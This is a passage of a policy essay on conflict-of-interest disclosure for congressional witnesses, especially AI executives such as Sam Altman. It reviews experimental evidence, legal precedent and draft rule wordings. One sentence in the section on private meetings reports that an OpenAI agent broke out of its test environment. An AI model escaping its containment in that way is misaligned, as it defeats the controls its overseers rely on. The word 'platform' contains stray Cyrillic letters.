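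In two later trials, researchers did not tell doctors what was being tested, and neither trial found a clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues asked 354 French general practitioners to read a summary of a real industry-funded trial. Compared with no disclosure, the doctors' confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts of interest. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and its results are consistent with a drop of up to 1.3 points.

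The other trial, by Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of an invented study. Their average ratings were almost the same when they saw that a company had funded it (4.64 out of 10) and when they didn't (4.76), even though they agreed strongly that drug companies can influence study results (8.0 out of 10 on average).

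The results may differ because doctors discount research over a conflict of interest when something draws their attention to the conflict. If so, an aide assigned to look into a witness's finances would respond like the American internists, while a member skimming a form between meetings would respond like the French and Dutch doctors. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in country, specialty and materials.

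Listeners can discount a claim too heavily. The American internists became less willing to believe good trials as well as bad ones. Altman could be right about fusion even though he owns part of Helion, and a senator who ignored him because of that stake might make a worse decision. Ideally, the senator would check what he said.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Many experts with conflicts of interest sincerely believe their own advice. If senators learn of an executive's investment and then find the executive honest and enthusiastic, they may wrongly conclude that the advice is unbiased.

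### Listeners who have already taken a side

The estimators in the coin-jar experiment wanted the right answer because they earned more for it, but members of Congress often have a position before the hearing starts. Bruton and Sacco found that when people assessed researchers' financial disclosures, their judgments tended to follow their own interests or those of their institutions.

Partisanship could have a similar effect at a hearing. A member who wants light regulation could see an executive's shares as proof of commitment to the industry, while one who wants strict regulation could use the same shares to dismiss a sound argument. In Litan's case, the senator who asked for details of the funding supported the rule Litan was criticising. Disclosure is therefore likely to matter most to undecided members and to give the others material for arguments they already wanted to make.

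### Avoiding a conflict to have nothing to disclose

Disclosure worked much better when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein had advisers help other people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict, because they would earn more if the other person's estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who didn't have to. The coin-jar experiment had a similar result.

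In the second experiment, advisers could choose between a payment that created a conflict of interest and a payment for accuracy. The share who chose the conflicted payment was 63% when they did not have to disclose their choice and 33% when they did. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advice recipients whose estimates were within ten dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%.

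A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added the option of voluntary disclosure:

| Disclosure | Advisers who accepted the conflict |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Voluntary | 24% |
| Compulsory | 16% |

Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, partly because the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. All the advisers without a conflict disclosed that they had none, as the unraveling argument predicts, and 55% of those with a conflict disclosed it. But advisers who accepted the conflict overstated the number of dots by about 140 under all three arrangements. Disclosure improved the advice by reducing the number of conflicted advisers, but it did not make the remaining ones more honest.

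This limits what a witness rule could achieve. The advisers who turned down the conflict in the second experiment gave up about $1.50 on average. Altman would have had to forgo a stake worth more than a billion dollars to avoid his conflict over fusion, and founders can hardly avoid owning part of their own companies. Sah and Loewenstein argue that the deterrent effect of disclosure grows with the temptation, because a larger conflict does more harm to a person's reputation. That may be true for a doctor offered a free holiday, but no plausible embarrassment at a hearing would cost an executive a billion dollars.

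A rule might still affect smaller decisions, such as whether to join a supplier's board or invest in a start-up that is negotiating with the executive's employer. Sah notes that people are more likely to avoid a conflict if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose it. A rule that applied only after an invitation to testify would come too late to affect most investments. A company could also avoid the disclosure by sending an executive with fewer outside interests, but the chief executive's incentives would not change.

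Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, that spending, which included gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein acknowledge that they can't tell whether doctors or companies were responsible.

### A record that others can check

A disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't affect the people who hear the advice. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on ProPublica's website of drug company payments. A database that patients can't use will protect few of them. But in the cases of José Baselga and Richard Burr, it took only a few reporters to turn public records into news.

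In the laboratory experiments, nobody investigated the coin-jar advisers afterwards or published what they had said. A congressional witness faces opposing staff, business rivals and reporters, any of whom can study a disclosure for months and tell members what they find. The low rates of discounting in the experiments therefore don't show that a public record would be useless.

Legislators may vote before anyone examines a disclosure, and outsiders can't easily verify a stake in a private fund. But a written answer gives outsiders a specific claim to check. If a form had asked Altman in May 2023 about his interests in OpenAI through investment funds, reporters could have compared his answer with Marcus's findings that December and with Altman's testimony in Oakland in 2026.

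## The case for a duty to disclose, tested premise by premise

In 2009 Jonathan Gruber, a health economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the Senate Finance Committee on health care reform. Chuck Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, believed he was an unbiased expert. Grassley later learned that the administration had paid Gruber more than $400,000 to help advance its proposals. When Grassley complained, Gruber replied that, as far as he could recall, "no Member or staffer ever asked me whether I held any government contracts".

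Grassley responded in September 2010 with the Witness Sunshine Resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 665* (2010). It would have made every Senate witness disclose substantial financial interests directly related to the hearing. The Senate did not adopt it, but Grassley's reasons apply to AI executives too. In general form, the argument runs:

1. What witnesses say at hearings affects the law.
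2. A witness's holdings give legislators a reason to weigh the testimony differently.
3. Legislators don't already know about the indirect holdings.
4. Disclosure would help them weigh the testimony.
5. The costs of disclosure are acceptable.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has little reason to oppose a duty to disclose. But each premise has critics, and some are easier to defend than others.

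### Does testimony change the law?

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal never became law. In September 2026 Congress adjourned until after the midterm elections without passing any law to regulate AI, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026). By then executives were calling for regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as meeting "political intransigence". Later that month several of them met President Trump at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

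Some political scientists think hearings are mainly theatre, in which members show voters where they stand and witnesses supply quotations. Scott Pardee, an economist at Middlebury College, told Reuters that congressional staff "choose academics based on their point of view". *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) describes a search that found virtually no effects of interest groups' public advocacy on policy, though the paper suggests that information given at hearings could matter more. Testimony does not seem to carry special weight with the public either. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) reports a series of experiments in which telling people a statement came from congressional or court testimony rarely made it more convincing.

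On the other side, Ban, Park and You (2025), in *How Congress Gathers Information*, point out that members of Congress are not experts in most of the fields they legislate on and rely on outsiders for information. Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, examined whether hearing testimony influenced a 2017 bill on nuclear waste. They compared the bill before and after committee action, then used a language model to match each change with statements at a hearing and rate how closely the two agreed. Testimony appeared to influence the technical changes but not the organisational or symbolic ones. The changes more often reflected a speaker's way of describing a problem than the speaker's words. The study covers only one bill, and a match doesn't prove that testimony caused the change, because the drafters could have got the same idea from someone else.

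Witnesses can also influence what Congress discusses. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, opened an AI hearing in April 2025 by saying that the hearing "came from" a talk at the Library of Congress by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *Opening Statement*, Guthrie (2025) recalled leaving the talk convinced that all of Congress should hear it.

The lack of legislation is weak evidence that executives have no influence, because the four who testified in May 2025 asked for light regulation, and Congress has not imposed heavy regulation since. Gridlock might have produced the same result without them. The evidence supports the modest claim that testimony sometimes affects the technical parts of a bill and the subjects a committee takes up. That may justify a short disclosure form, but hardly an expensive investigation of every witness.

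### What a holding adds to an argument

Opponents of disclosure for chief executives often reply that everyone knows these executives want their companies to do well. That is true, and it is nearly all a legislator needs to know about most of them, but Altman is an exception. Most chief executives have invested heavily in their own companies, whereas his wealth comes from stakes in hundreds of others, according to QOSHE's *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman's Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article. A senator who assumed in 2023 that Altman had the usual founder's stake would have dropped that assumption when Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI.

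Counterparty holdings can also conflict with the employer's interest. The head of an AI company normally wants cheap electricity. Suppose a witness in that job owns no shares in the employer but owns a third of its power supplier, which the employer pays $1 billion a year. A law that let the supplier charge 10% more would cost the employer $100 million a year, and the witness's share of the extra revenue would be about $33 million. A senator who knew only the witness's job would wrongly assume that the witness would gain from lower electricity prices.

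People inside OpenAI seem to have worried about this. The House Oversight Committee's letter to Altman cites press reports that his proposal to invest in Helion "unnerved" some employees, and that they stayed out of an online discussion of the deal because they feared a court might one day read their comments.

A deeper objection is that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. René Stulz, an economist at Ohio State University, told a House committee in 2009 that regulators should be wary of slowing the financial industry's progress in managing risk. He did not mention that he was also a director of several financial firms, and he told Reuters that he did not consider these ties relevant. The directorships had no bearing on whether his reasoning was sound, so rejecting it because of them would be a fallacy.

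But members can't check every claim by reasoning about it. At the April 2025 hearing, Schmidt predicted that AI systems more intelligent than humans could arrive within a decade and said "We need to get there first", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025). A committee that acts on such a forecast relies on the forecaster's judgment. Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, told Reuters that people with a financial incentive to see things a certain way will do so, "not because you're bad but because you are human".

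A stake can also count in a witness's favour. Someone who has put $375 million into fusion evidently thinks it can work, and one member might trust the forecast more for that reason, while another might trust it less because of the same stake. Both would be treating the holding as relevant evidence and disagreeing only about how to weigh it.

### Could members find out for themselves?

Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, testified to the Senate on financial reform in February 2010. He did not mention that he was a director of Lazard, a Wall Street firm that had paid him about $260,000 in cash and stock the year before. When Reuters asked him about this for its review of academic witnesses, he replied, "My membership on the Lazard board is a matter of public record" (Flitter, Cooke and da Costa, *For some professors, disclosure is academic*).

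Scott was right, and an aide could have found the directorship in a few minutes. But Gerald Epstein, the economist who studied his colleagues' undisclosed ties, doubted that people would bother to look up someone whom a programme or newspaper had introduced simply as a professor. A limited partner with an interest in a private company also can't use Scott's defence, because there is usually no public record to check.

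Members can ask witnesses about their interests, but to ask a useful question they need some idea of what to look for. Nobody asked Gruber. Kennedy did ask Altman about his money, but Altman's answer left out his interest through Y Combinator. In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman requesting information about OpenAI's "conflict of interest protections", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). The list of his stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI came out only at the trial in 2026.

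Members of the minority party have less power to ask. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026 and wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Johnson could make that happen, as Stanciuc reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026).

Laws against lying don't solve this problem, because they rarely cover silence or, after *Bronston*, answers that are true but evasive. With a form, every witness would get the same question before the hearing. Grassley had learned from his experience with Gruber that "chasing answers on the back end" is much harder than requiring them at the start.

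### Would members use the answers?

The claim that disclosure would help legislators is the hardest of the five to defend. In the experiments with coin jars and lotteries, people who were told of an adviser's conflict often discounted the advice too little, and some followed it more than they would have without the disclosure. Members of Congress may also have their own interests. Common Dreams reported that the news site Sludge had counted 105 members, about one in five, whose households had invested in AI companies or AI infrastructure. A member who owns shares in a chip maker gains from many of the same policies as the testifying executive, and has little reason to scrutinize the executive's holdings.

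A form could even do harm by giving false reassurance. If a witness writes "none", members may conclude that the witness has nothing to gain, although the form may not have asked about the relevant kind of interest.

Honest witnesses can also disagree with members about what is relevant. Susan Wachter, a professor of real estate at the University of Pennsylvania, testified to Congress three times about the American mortgage market in the period Reuters reviewed. She did not mention her consulting for the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle or for GE Financial. One project concerned subprime housing in Canada and the other rents in New York, and she told Reuters "neither occurred to me". She could have sincerely written "none" on a form that asked only for related interests. A member might have agreed, or might have thought Canadian subprime housing was close enough to mention.

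The risk of false reassurance is a good reason to avoid a vague or narrow disclosure form, but a poor reason to have no form at all, since Altman's remark about equity reassured senators without one. The case for disclosure depends heavily on reporters, rivals and opposing staff being able to check a written answer, and less on legislators adjusting for a conflict of interest by themselves.

### Privacy, absent witnesses and private meetings

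A full list of someone's investments could attract criminals and would satisfy idle curiosity. It could also reveal other people's business, because venture funds often require their partners to keep the portfolio confidential. These are strong objections to making witnesses disclose all their wealth, but much weaker ones to a short list of companies related to the hearing, with values given in ranges. Such a list does not reveal where anyone lives or banks, and senators already publish far more about themselves.

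Some witnesses have disclosed their interests with very little effort. John Geanakoplos, a Yale economist, told a House committee that he was a partner in "a hedge fund that trades mortgage-backed securities". Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago disclosed in a footnote to his written statement that he consulted for a company owned by 20 banks. But an executive with hundreds of investments would need to write a longer disclosure.

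Opponents also warn that witnesses will decline to appear. The House told Grassley that its disclosure rule had not overburdened or discouraged witnesses. He overstated that rule when he presented the House as already requiring what he proposed, because the House form at the time covered only federal money. The House's experience is therefore weak evidence of how billionaires would react to questions about their private wealth. Executives' desire for a платform is a better reason to expect them to appear. A company could still send a deputy with fewer outside investments. The committee could refuse the substitute, but it would then have to decide whether the disclosure justified a subpoena.

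A more serious risk is that executives would replace public testimony with private meetings, which they already hold often. In July 2026, days after an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, 2026). A witness rule would not cover that meeting. If the rule drove even a few executives away from hearings, the public would lose their testimony, and members would get the same advice in private, with no disclosure and no critics present. Nobody knows how many executives would stop testifying, but a light requirement would give them less reason to.

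### Disclosures as weapons

Rivals and political opponents can use a list of holdings to attack a witness whose arguments they dislike. Something like this happened to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In 2024 he helped draft SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI models, and the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. He had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company. That July the news site Pirate Wires described Gray Swan as a compliance company and suggested that Hendrycks could profit from the bill because developers would need audits.

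Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's requirements. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and continue as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sympathised with the bill's supporters, estimated that he gave up about $20 million in equity and blamed "trolls" for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

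The case can support either side. If Hendrycks expected no benefit from the bill, critics cost him a fortune over the mere appearance of a conflict of interest. But a legislator considering an AI safety bill would reasonably want to know that one of its main advocates co-owned an AI safety company, even if the company had a good answer to the accusation. No disclosure form was needed to raise the accusation, because Gray Swan had just launched publicly and a reporter made the connection.

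Critics have made similar complaints about the scrutiny of Altman. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* noted that the Oversight Committee's letter arrived during Altman's court fight with Musk. Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* accused Republicans of pursuing Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments. Selective scrutiny is a reason to ask everyone the same questions. Under a general rule, a committee chair could not require a list of interests from an opponent's witness without requiring one from an ally's. The rule would give partisans more material, but it would also let witnesses explain their interests before an opponent described them. That may not protect them, as Robert Litan found when he volunteered the name of his funder.

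Taken together, the burdens of disclosure look acceptable for a narrow requirement but doubtful for a broad one. Because the benefit is uncertain, a legislature has no good reason to make witnesses disclose all their finances for an afternoon of testimony.

### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution lets each chamber of Congress set its own rules, so the House or Senate can make disclosure a condition of testifying without the other's agreement or the president's signature. Grassley's resolution would have amended the Senate's standing rules and let a committee's chair and senior minority member excuse a witness for good cause. An invited witness who objected to the form could decline to appear, but the legal questions are harder when a committee compels testimony.

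Under federal law, a witness summoned by Congress commits a misdemeanor by refusing to answer a question "pertinent to the question under inquiry". The U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction under this law in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). Watkins, a union organiser, had appeared before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities in 1954. He spoke freely about his own past cooperation with the Communist Party but would not say whether certain other people had once been members. He believed they had left the movement and that the questions were outside the committee's proper work.

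The Court found that the committee had never made its subject clear enough for Watkins to judge whether the questions were pertinent. The chairman's opening statement gave only a general sketch of the committee's past efforts. The Court held that if a witness objects, the committee must state the subject under inquiry and explain how the question relates to it, unless this is already plain. Congress also has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure".

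A committee considering a bill on electricity for data centres could easily meet this test if it asked about a witness's shares in power companies. It would struggle to explain why it needed a list of the witness's debts or a spouse's unrelated savings. Pertinence is harder to judge when a hearing has a title as broad as "Winning the AI Race", because almost any technology investment might be pertinent, or none. A committee that wanted enforceable answers would be wise to name the bills or questions under discussion when it summoned the witness.

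A witness could also argue that compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment's protections of speech and association. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must balance the witness's interests against the government's. It ruled for the government, allowing a House subcommittee to ask about Communist Party membership. It reached a similar result in *Wilkinson v. United States* (1961), where it noted that the subcommittee had told the witness why its question was pertinent. According to Deschler's Precedents, a collection of House precedents, courts declined to apply the stricter "clear and present danger" test to congressional inquiries because such inquiries help establish whether a danger exists.

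These witnesses were protecting their political associations. A stake in a fusion company is commercial, so an executive would probably have a weaker claim to keep it private. An advocacy group would have a stronger claim to withhold its donors' names from a committee, because giving money to a cause is closer to political association. A disclosure rule that covered nonprofit witnesses would therefore have to treat donors' names more carefully than shareholdings.

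### Bankers, drug makers and oil companies

Bank, drug and oil executives also advise Congress on laws that affect their wealth, so a rule for AI executives alone needs a reason. The nearest comparison is the debate over financial reform after 2008, when many academics did not disclose their ties to Wall Street. Inside Higher Ed contrasted them with academics who took money from drug companies and whom federal rules required to disclose it when they wrote or spoke about the companies' products.

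An AI executive's financial interests can be harder to trace than those of an executive in another industry. The head of a long-established oil company usually owns many of its listed shares, and anyone can look up that holding. Several of the most important AI companies stayed private while their leaders were advising Congress, and suppliers and customers in the industry often own parts of one another. Members of Congress also have fewer independent sources to check AI executives against. A drug company has to show its trial results to a regulator before it can sell a new drug, but no federal agency has to approve an AI model, partly because executives such as Altman have argued against it.

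These differences strengthen the case for disclosure but don't make AI unique. Anthropic and SpaceX have now published ownership tables, which removes part of the secrecy. Sam Bankman-Fried's undisclosed stake in his exchange's customer was the same kind of interest in a different industry. It is also hard to define an AI executive. Schmidt's fellow witnesses in April 2025 included Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for training models, and Manish Bhatia of Micron, which makes memory chips for AI and many other uses. A month later Marc Bhargava, a managing director of the venture firm General Catalyst, testified on AI regulation (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*). A rule limited to people who run AI companies might have missed him, although venture investors are the people most likely to hold stakes in AI companies through funds.

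A general rule would avoid these problems of definition. It would also treat a banker testifying on banking the same way as Altman testifying on AI, and most witnesses would have little to disclose.

### Safety researchers, academics and nonprofit witnesses

An undisclosed interest is more misleading when a witness appears to be independent. Grassley would have expected an insurance executive to profit from insurance, but he had trusted Gruber as a professor. Schmidt ran no AI company in April 2025, and before the hearing Axios (2025) listed him as Google's former chief executive and the founder and chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. According to a CNBC investigation reposted by Newsio, he had invested directly in several AI start-ups while he chaired a federal commission on AI. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, and the commission was designed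 to include people from industry. Still, the investments gave him a financial interest in the AI industry's growth that his nonprofit title did not suggest.

Researchers who warn about AI can also have ties to AI companies. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks was advising both companies without equity, for $1 a year from xAI and $12 from Scale. He told TIME that he had accepted the xAI terms to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Pirate Wires, his nonprofit had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the risks of AI.

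A research grant creates a different interest from equity. It pays for work the funder wants done, and a researcher who expects another grant has a reason not to disappoint the funder. But a new law does not usually multiply the value of a grant, as it might the value of a founder's shares. Legislators would learn most from a form that listed the two separately. A form that put a $50,000 grant and a $5 billion stake under the same heading would make the academic and the founder look equally conflicted.

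Former employees raise another difficulty. In September 2024 four critics of the industry testified to a Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). They included Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI. Saunders told senators that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build systems that could outperform people at most economically valuable work (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

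People who leave AI companies often keep shares in them. A former employee who owns shares and asks for stricter rules may be arguing against their own financial interest, and disclosing the shares would make the warning more credible. Disclosure could also bring unwelcome attention. Former OpenAI employees have accused the company of threatening to take away their vested equity unless they gave up the right to criticise it. But the company already knows who its shareholders are, so it would learn little from a disclosure form that it could use against them.

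These witnesses should therefore answer the same questions as executives, in proportion to what they own. If they were exempt, a company could also easily avoid the rule by supporting a friendly professor or nonprofit and letting them testify instead. But a rule for hearing witnesses would not cover private advice, which experts outside industry can give as easily as executives can. For example, Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026 with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, as Stan reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

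## How a rule could be written, and what each version would catch

The wording of a legislature's disclosure rule would determine whether an executive had to report a stake like Altman's third of Helion.

### The drafter's choices

A rule could apply only to AI executives or, like the existing House rule, to every witness from outside government. The broader rule would avoid having to define an AI company. Neither would cover private meetings, but Congress could cover those by extending the Lobbying Disclosure Act to executives who lobby for only a few days and adding a question about their investments.

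Drafters must also decide which interests count. A rule that covers only shares and options will miss board seats, control over other people's money, and shares that an employer has promised but not yet granted.

A minimum size keeps trivial holdings off the form. Officials must list assets worth more than $1,000, but the same threshold would produce very long lists for a venture investor. A percentage would be a poor threshold, because even 1% of OpenAI is worth more than $8 billion. A sum such as $100,000 would exclude most professors' shareholdings and still include any stake likely to matter to a billionaire.

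The threshold also affects look-through, the requirement to list what a fund or trust owns. Someone with $80,000 in a venture fund normally has less than that in any one of its companies, so a $100,000 threshold would spare them from asking the fund for its portfolio. A drafter could instead require witnesses to list only the fund holdings they already know about. That is easier for passive investors, but it gives them a reason to avoid learning what their funds own.

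Value bands protect privacy, but the top band in ethics disclosures, "over $50 million", is too low for AI founders. Exact sums can be misleading for private companies, whose value is uncertain and can change quickly. Altman's Helion stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025. New investment in June 2026 raised its value to at least $4.1 billion, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensationally written Chinese summary of American press reports. A witness could report the percentage owned and the company's latest valuation, and staff could calculate the stake's value.

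Officials' financial disclosure reports include the assets of a spouse and dependent children, while the House witness rule covers no relatives. If a rule left out spouses, an executive could avoid disclosing shares by putting them in a spouse's name. Including siblings and adult children would also catch shares transferred to them, but a witness can't force those relatives to reveal what they own.

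Timing matters because House committees normally announce a hearing only a week ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service. A look-back period would cover recently sold stakes, such as Altman's Reddit shares. A rule could also cover deals still under negotiation, though this might force companies to reveal confidential talks.

Committee staff can check answers about public companies against securities filings, but they have no list of a private company's suppliers. The witness's employer has a list of its own suppliers, so its lawyers could compare that list with the witness's holdings and certify the result. Publishing the forms would let outsiders check them too. Shaw reported that the House's 2021 rules package called for improving the online repository for committee documents, including witness forms.

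As a penalty, POGO recommended barring anyone who broke the House rule from testifying to Congress again. This would hurt a think-tank scholar, whose job partly depends on testifying, much more than a chief executive who would rather not testify. Prosecutors could use section 1001 against a witness who lied on a required form. A committee could also print a correction beside the testimony, which would be quicker and would inform later readers of the record.

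### Five versions and six holdings

The comparison below uses these five versions of a rule:

- **House rule:** the Truth in Testimony rule, extended unchanged to the Senate.
- **SEC-style:** witnesses list every company related to the hearing, public or private, in which they are beneficial owners under Rule 13d-3, with no minimum size.
- **Ethics-style:** witnesses file the same report as senior officials, including look-through.
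- **Counterparty list:** witnesses list their own stakes in companies that trade with their employer.
- **Oath question:** every witness answers under oath, "Do you have any financial interest in the subject of this hearing?"

| Holding | House rule | SEC-style | Ethics-style | Counterparty list | Oath question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's shares in the employer | Position only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
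| Passive interest in the employer through a fund | No | No | Usually | No | Perhaps |
| Fund controlled without profit | Position only | Yes | Position only | No | No |
| A third of an energy supplier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Colleague's share of the chief executive's family fund | No | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Promised future equity in the employer | No | Only if due within 60 days | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |

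The House rule covers only government money and outside positions, so it misses nearly all ownership. Brockman would tick yes as an officer of OpenAI, but the form would not show his $30 billion stake. A person who controls a fund is probably its fiduciary and would also tick yes, but some committees don't ask for the fund's name on their forms. The energy stake would not appear, although a seat on the supplier's board would count as a position. Passive investors in a venture fund or a family fund have no position to report, and a promise of shares isn't a position either.

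An SEC-style rule covers shares that the witness can vote or sell, so it would include the fund the witness controls but miss the passive interests in the venture fund and the family fund. The pecuniary-interest test probably wouldn't help, because it also seems to exclude passive partners. Equity promised to the witness in three months would be left out too, because the rule only counts shares due within 60 days. The form would also need to show who profits from each holding, or readers could mistake a fund the witness controls for the witness's own wealth.

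An ethics-style report would reveal the most. Venture funds and family funds usually fail the tests for leaving out a fund's holdings, so a witness would have to list the companies they hold. The report would show the witness's position at the controlled fund but not the fund's holdings, because the witness has no right to its money. This gap is fairly minor, since a member who sees the position can ask about the fund. A signed award of future shares might count as an asset, but a grant that the board is only discussing would not. The report would also not show business links such as Helion's agreement with OpenAI.

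The counterparty list would supply that missing connection, but it covers only one of the six holdings. It leaves out stakes in the employer, whether the witness owns them directly, holds them through a fund or expects to receive them. It leaves out companies owned by a fund that the witness controls but does not profit from, even if several are the employer's customers, because the witness has no financial stake in them. Brockman's share of the family fund would also be missing, because the fund itself does not trade with OpenAI. Adding look-through would reveal any companies in the fund that do.

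The list would also have missed Helion until it signed its agreement with OpenAI in 2024, although Altman had recommended the company to OpenAI's board in late 2022. Including deals under discussion would solve this but sacrifice some commercial secrecy.

The oath question takes the least effort and could in principle cover every holding that might bring a profit, but the witness decides what counts. A founder would almost certainly answer yes. A passive investor might sincerely think that a small interest through a fund was too remote to mention, and Brockman might think the same of his share of the family fund. The owner of a third of a fusion company might not think a hearing on AI was about energy. A witness with promised equity could reason that shares not yet received are not an interest. Someone who controls a fund without profiting from it could truthfully answer no. Even after a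 "yes", a member would have only five minutes to find out how much the witness owned and in what.

More precise wording would solve some of these problems. If Kennedy had asked Altman, under oath, whether he owned any part of OpenAI, "including through an investment fund", a "no" would have been false, and *Bronston* would not have protected it.

A single written question could combine the useful parts of several versions:

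> List each company in which you or your household have an interest worth more than $100,000, if the company is your employer, trades with your employer, or is affected by the subjects named in your invitation. Include interests held through funds and trusts, equity anyone has promised you, and shares worth more than $100,000 that you can vote but don't profit from. Give the percentage in each case.

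This wording would cover all six holdings if each was above the threshold and the witness could find out what the funds owned. It would not cover a grant that a board had discussed but not promised, like Altman's in 2024.

### The work for a witness with hundreds of investments

According to the Forbes article that QOSHE reposted, Altman has stakes in hundreds of companies. The Chinese article about his investments says the *Wall Street Journal* identified more than 80, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. If both are right, the newspaper found only some of his holdings, and a list of only the companies that deal with OpenAI would be much shorter than a full list of his holdings.

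No published estimate of the work seems to exist, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a witness owns stakes in 400 companies directly and has money in 20 funds that own 50 companies each, for a total of 1,400 holdings. Suppose also that an assistant needs half a minute to decide whether a company is related to the hearing, and ten minutes to confirm and record the details of a holding.

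| Requirement | Companies to sort | Entries to complete | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every holding | None | 1,400 | 233 hours |
| Holdings related to the hearing | 1,400 | 60 | 22 hours |
| Related holdings above $100,000 | 800 | 30 | 12 hours |

The last row assumes that 12 of the funds are too small to contain a holding above the threshold, so nobody has to check what they hold. The subject-matter limit cuts the work from nearly six weeks full-time to less than three days. With the threshold added, an assistant could finish in a day and a half. Waiting for funds to send their portfolios might take longer than filling in the form, so a rule would need to let witnesses name any fund that had not replied in time. Later hearings would require only an update.

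A rule that covers only interests related to a hearing's subject shortens the disclosure more when the subject is narrow. The *New York Times* linked at least 449 of David Sacks's 708 technology investments to AI, so limiting disclosure to AI would have cut his list by little more than a third. Limiting it to electricity for data centres would probably have cut nearly all of it.

A subject-matter limit also lets witnesses leave out holdings they should disclose. The White House, for example, classified only 11 of Sacks's investments as AI interests. A committee can leave less to witnesses' judgment by listing the relevant industries in its invitation, such as chips, electricity, data centres and AI software.

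Most witnesses would finish the form much sooner. A professor with a pension and a few index funds could write "none" in a minute if it exempted large public funds, as the ethics rules do.

### Proposals and their fate

In 2021, the House tightened its witness rule by lengthening the look-back period, requiring earlier posting of forms and disclosure of foreign grants, and adding Katie Porter's question about fiduciary positions. Porter said members needed to know about "any risk of self dealing" by witnesses, according to Shaw. Her question is narrower than that purpose because it covers positions but not ownership.

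*H. Res. 8* (2021) made these changes in a short section of the House rules package for the new Congress. When Republicans won the House the following year, First Branch Forecast urged them to keep the changes in *The 118th House Rules Package Should Retain Fixes* (2022). The question survived the change of party control and was still in the rules in 2025.

POGO had earlier made four recommendations: extend the disclosure rule to the Senate, require disclosure of all foreign funding even if it is unrelated to the hearing, penalise violations, and make experts disclose their employer's funding even when they testify in a personal capacity. Porter's question partly addressed the last of these by revealing witnesses' own board seats. The other three have not become chamber-wide rules. None of the four would have required witnesses to disclose shares.

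In November 2021 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a stricter rule on foreign money, arguing that Congress does better work when "all the cards are face up". Axios' *Targeting foreign cash behind congressional testimony* reported that several witnesses had avoided the new disclosures that year by saying they were testifying in a personal capacity.

The House resolution *H. Res. 805* (2021) would have required witnesses to disclose their employers' federal and foreign-government money, whatever capacity they testified in and whatever the hearing was about. The requirement also covered clients that had paid the witness more than $5,000 in the past year and had received foreign-government money. A committee could have barred a witness for three years for a knowing and wilful violation.

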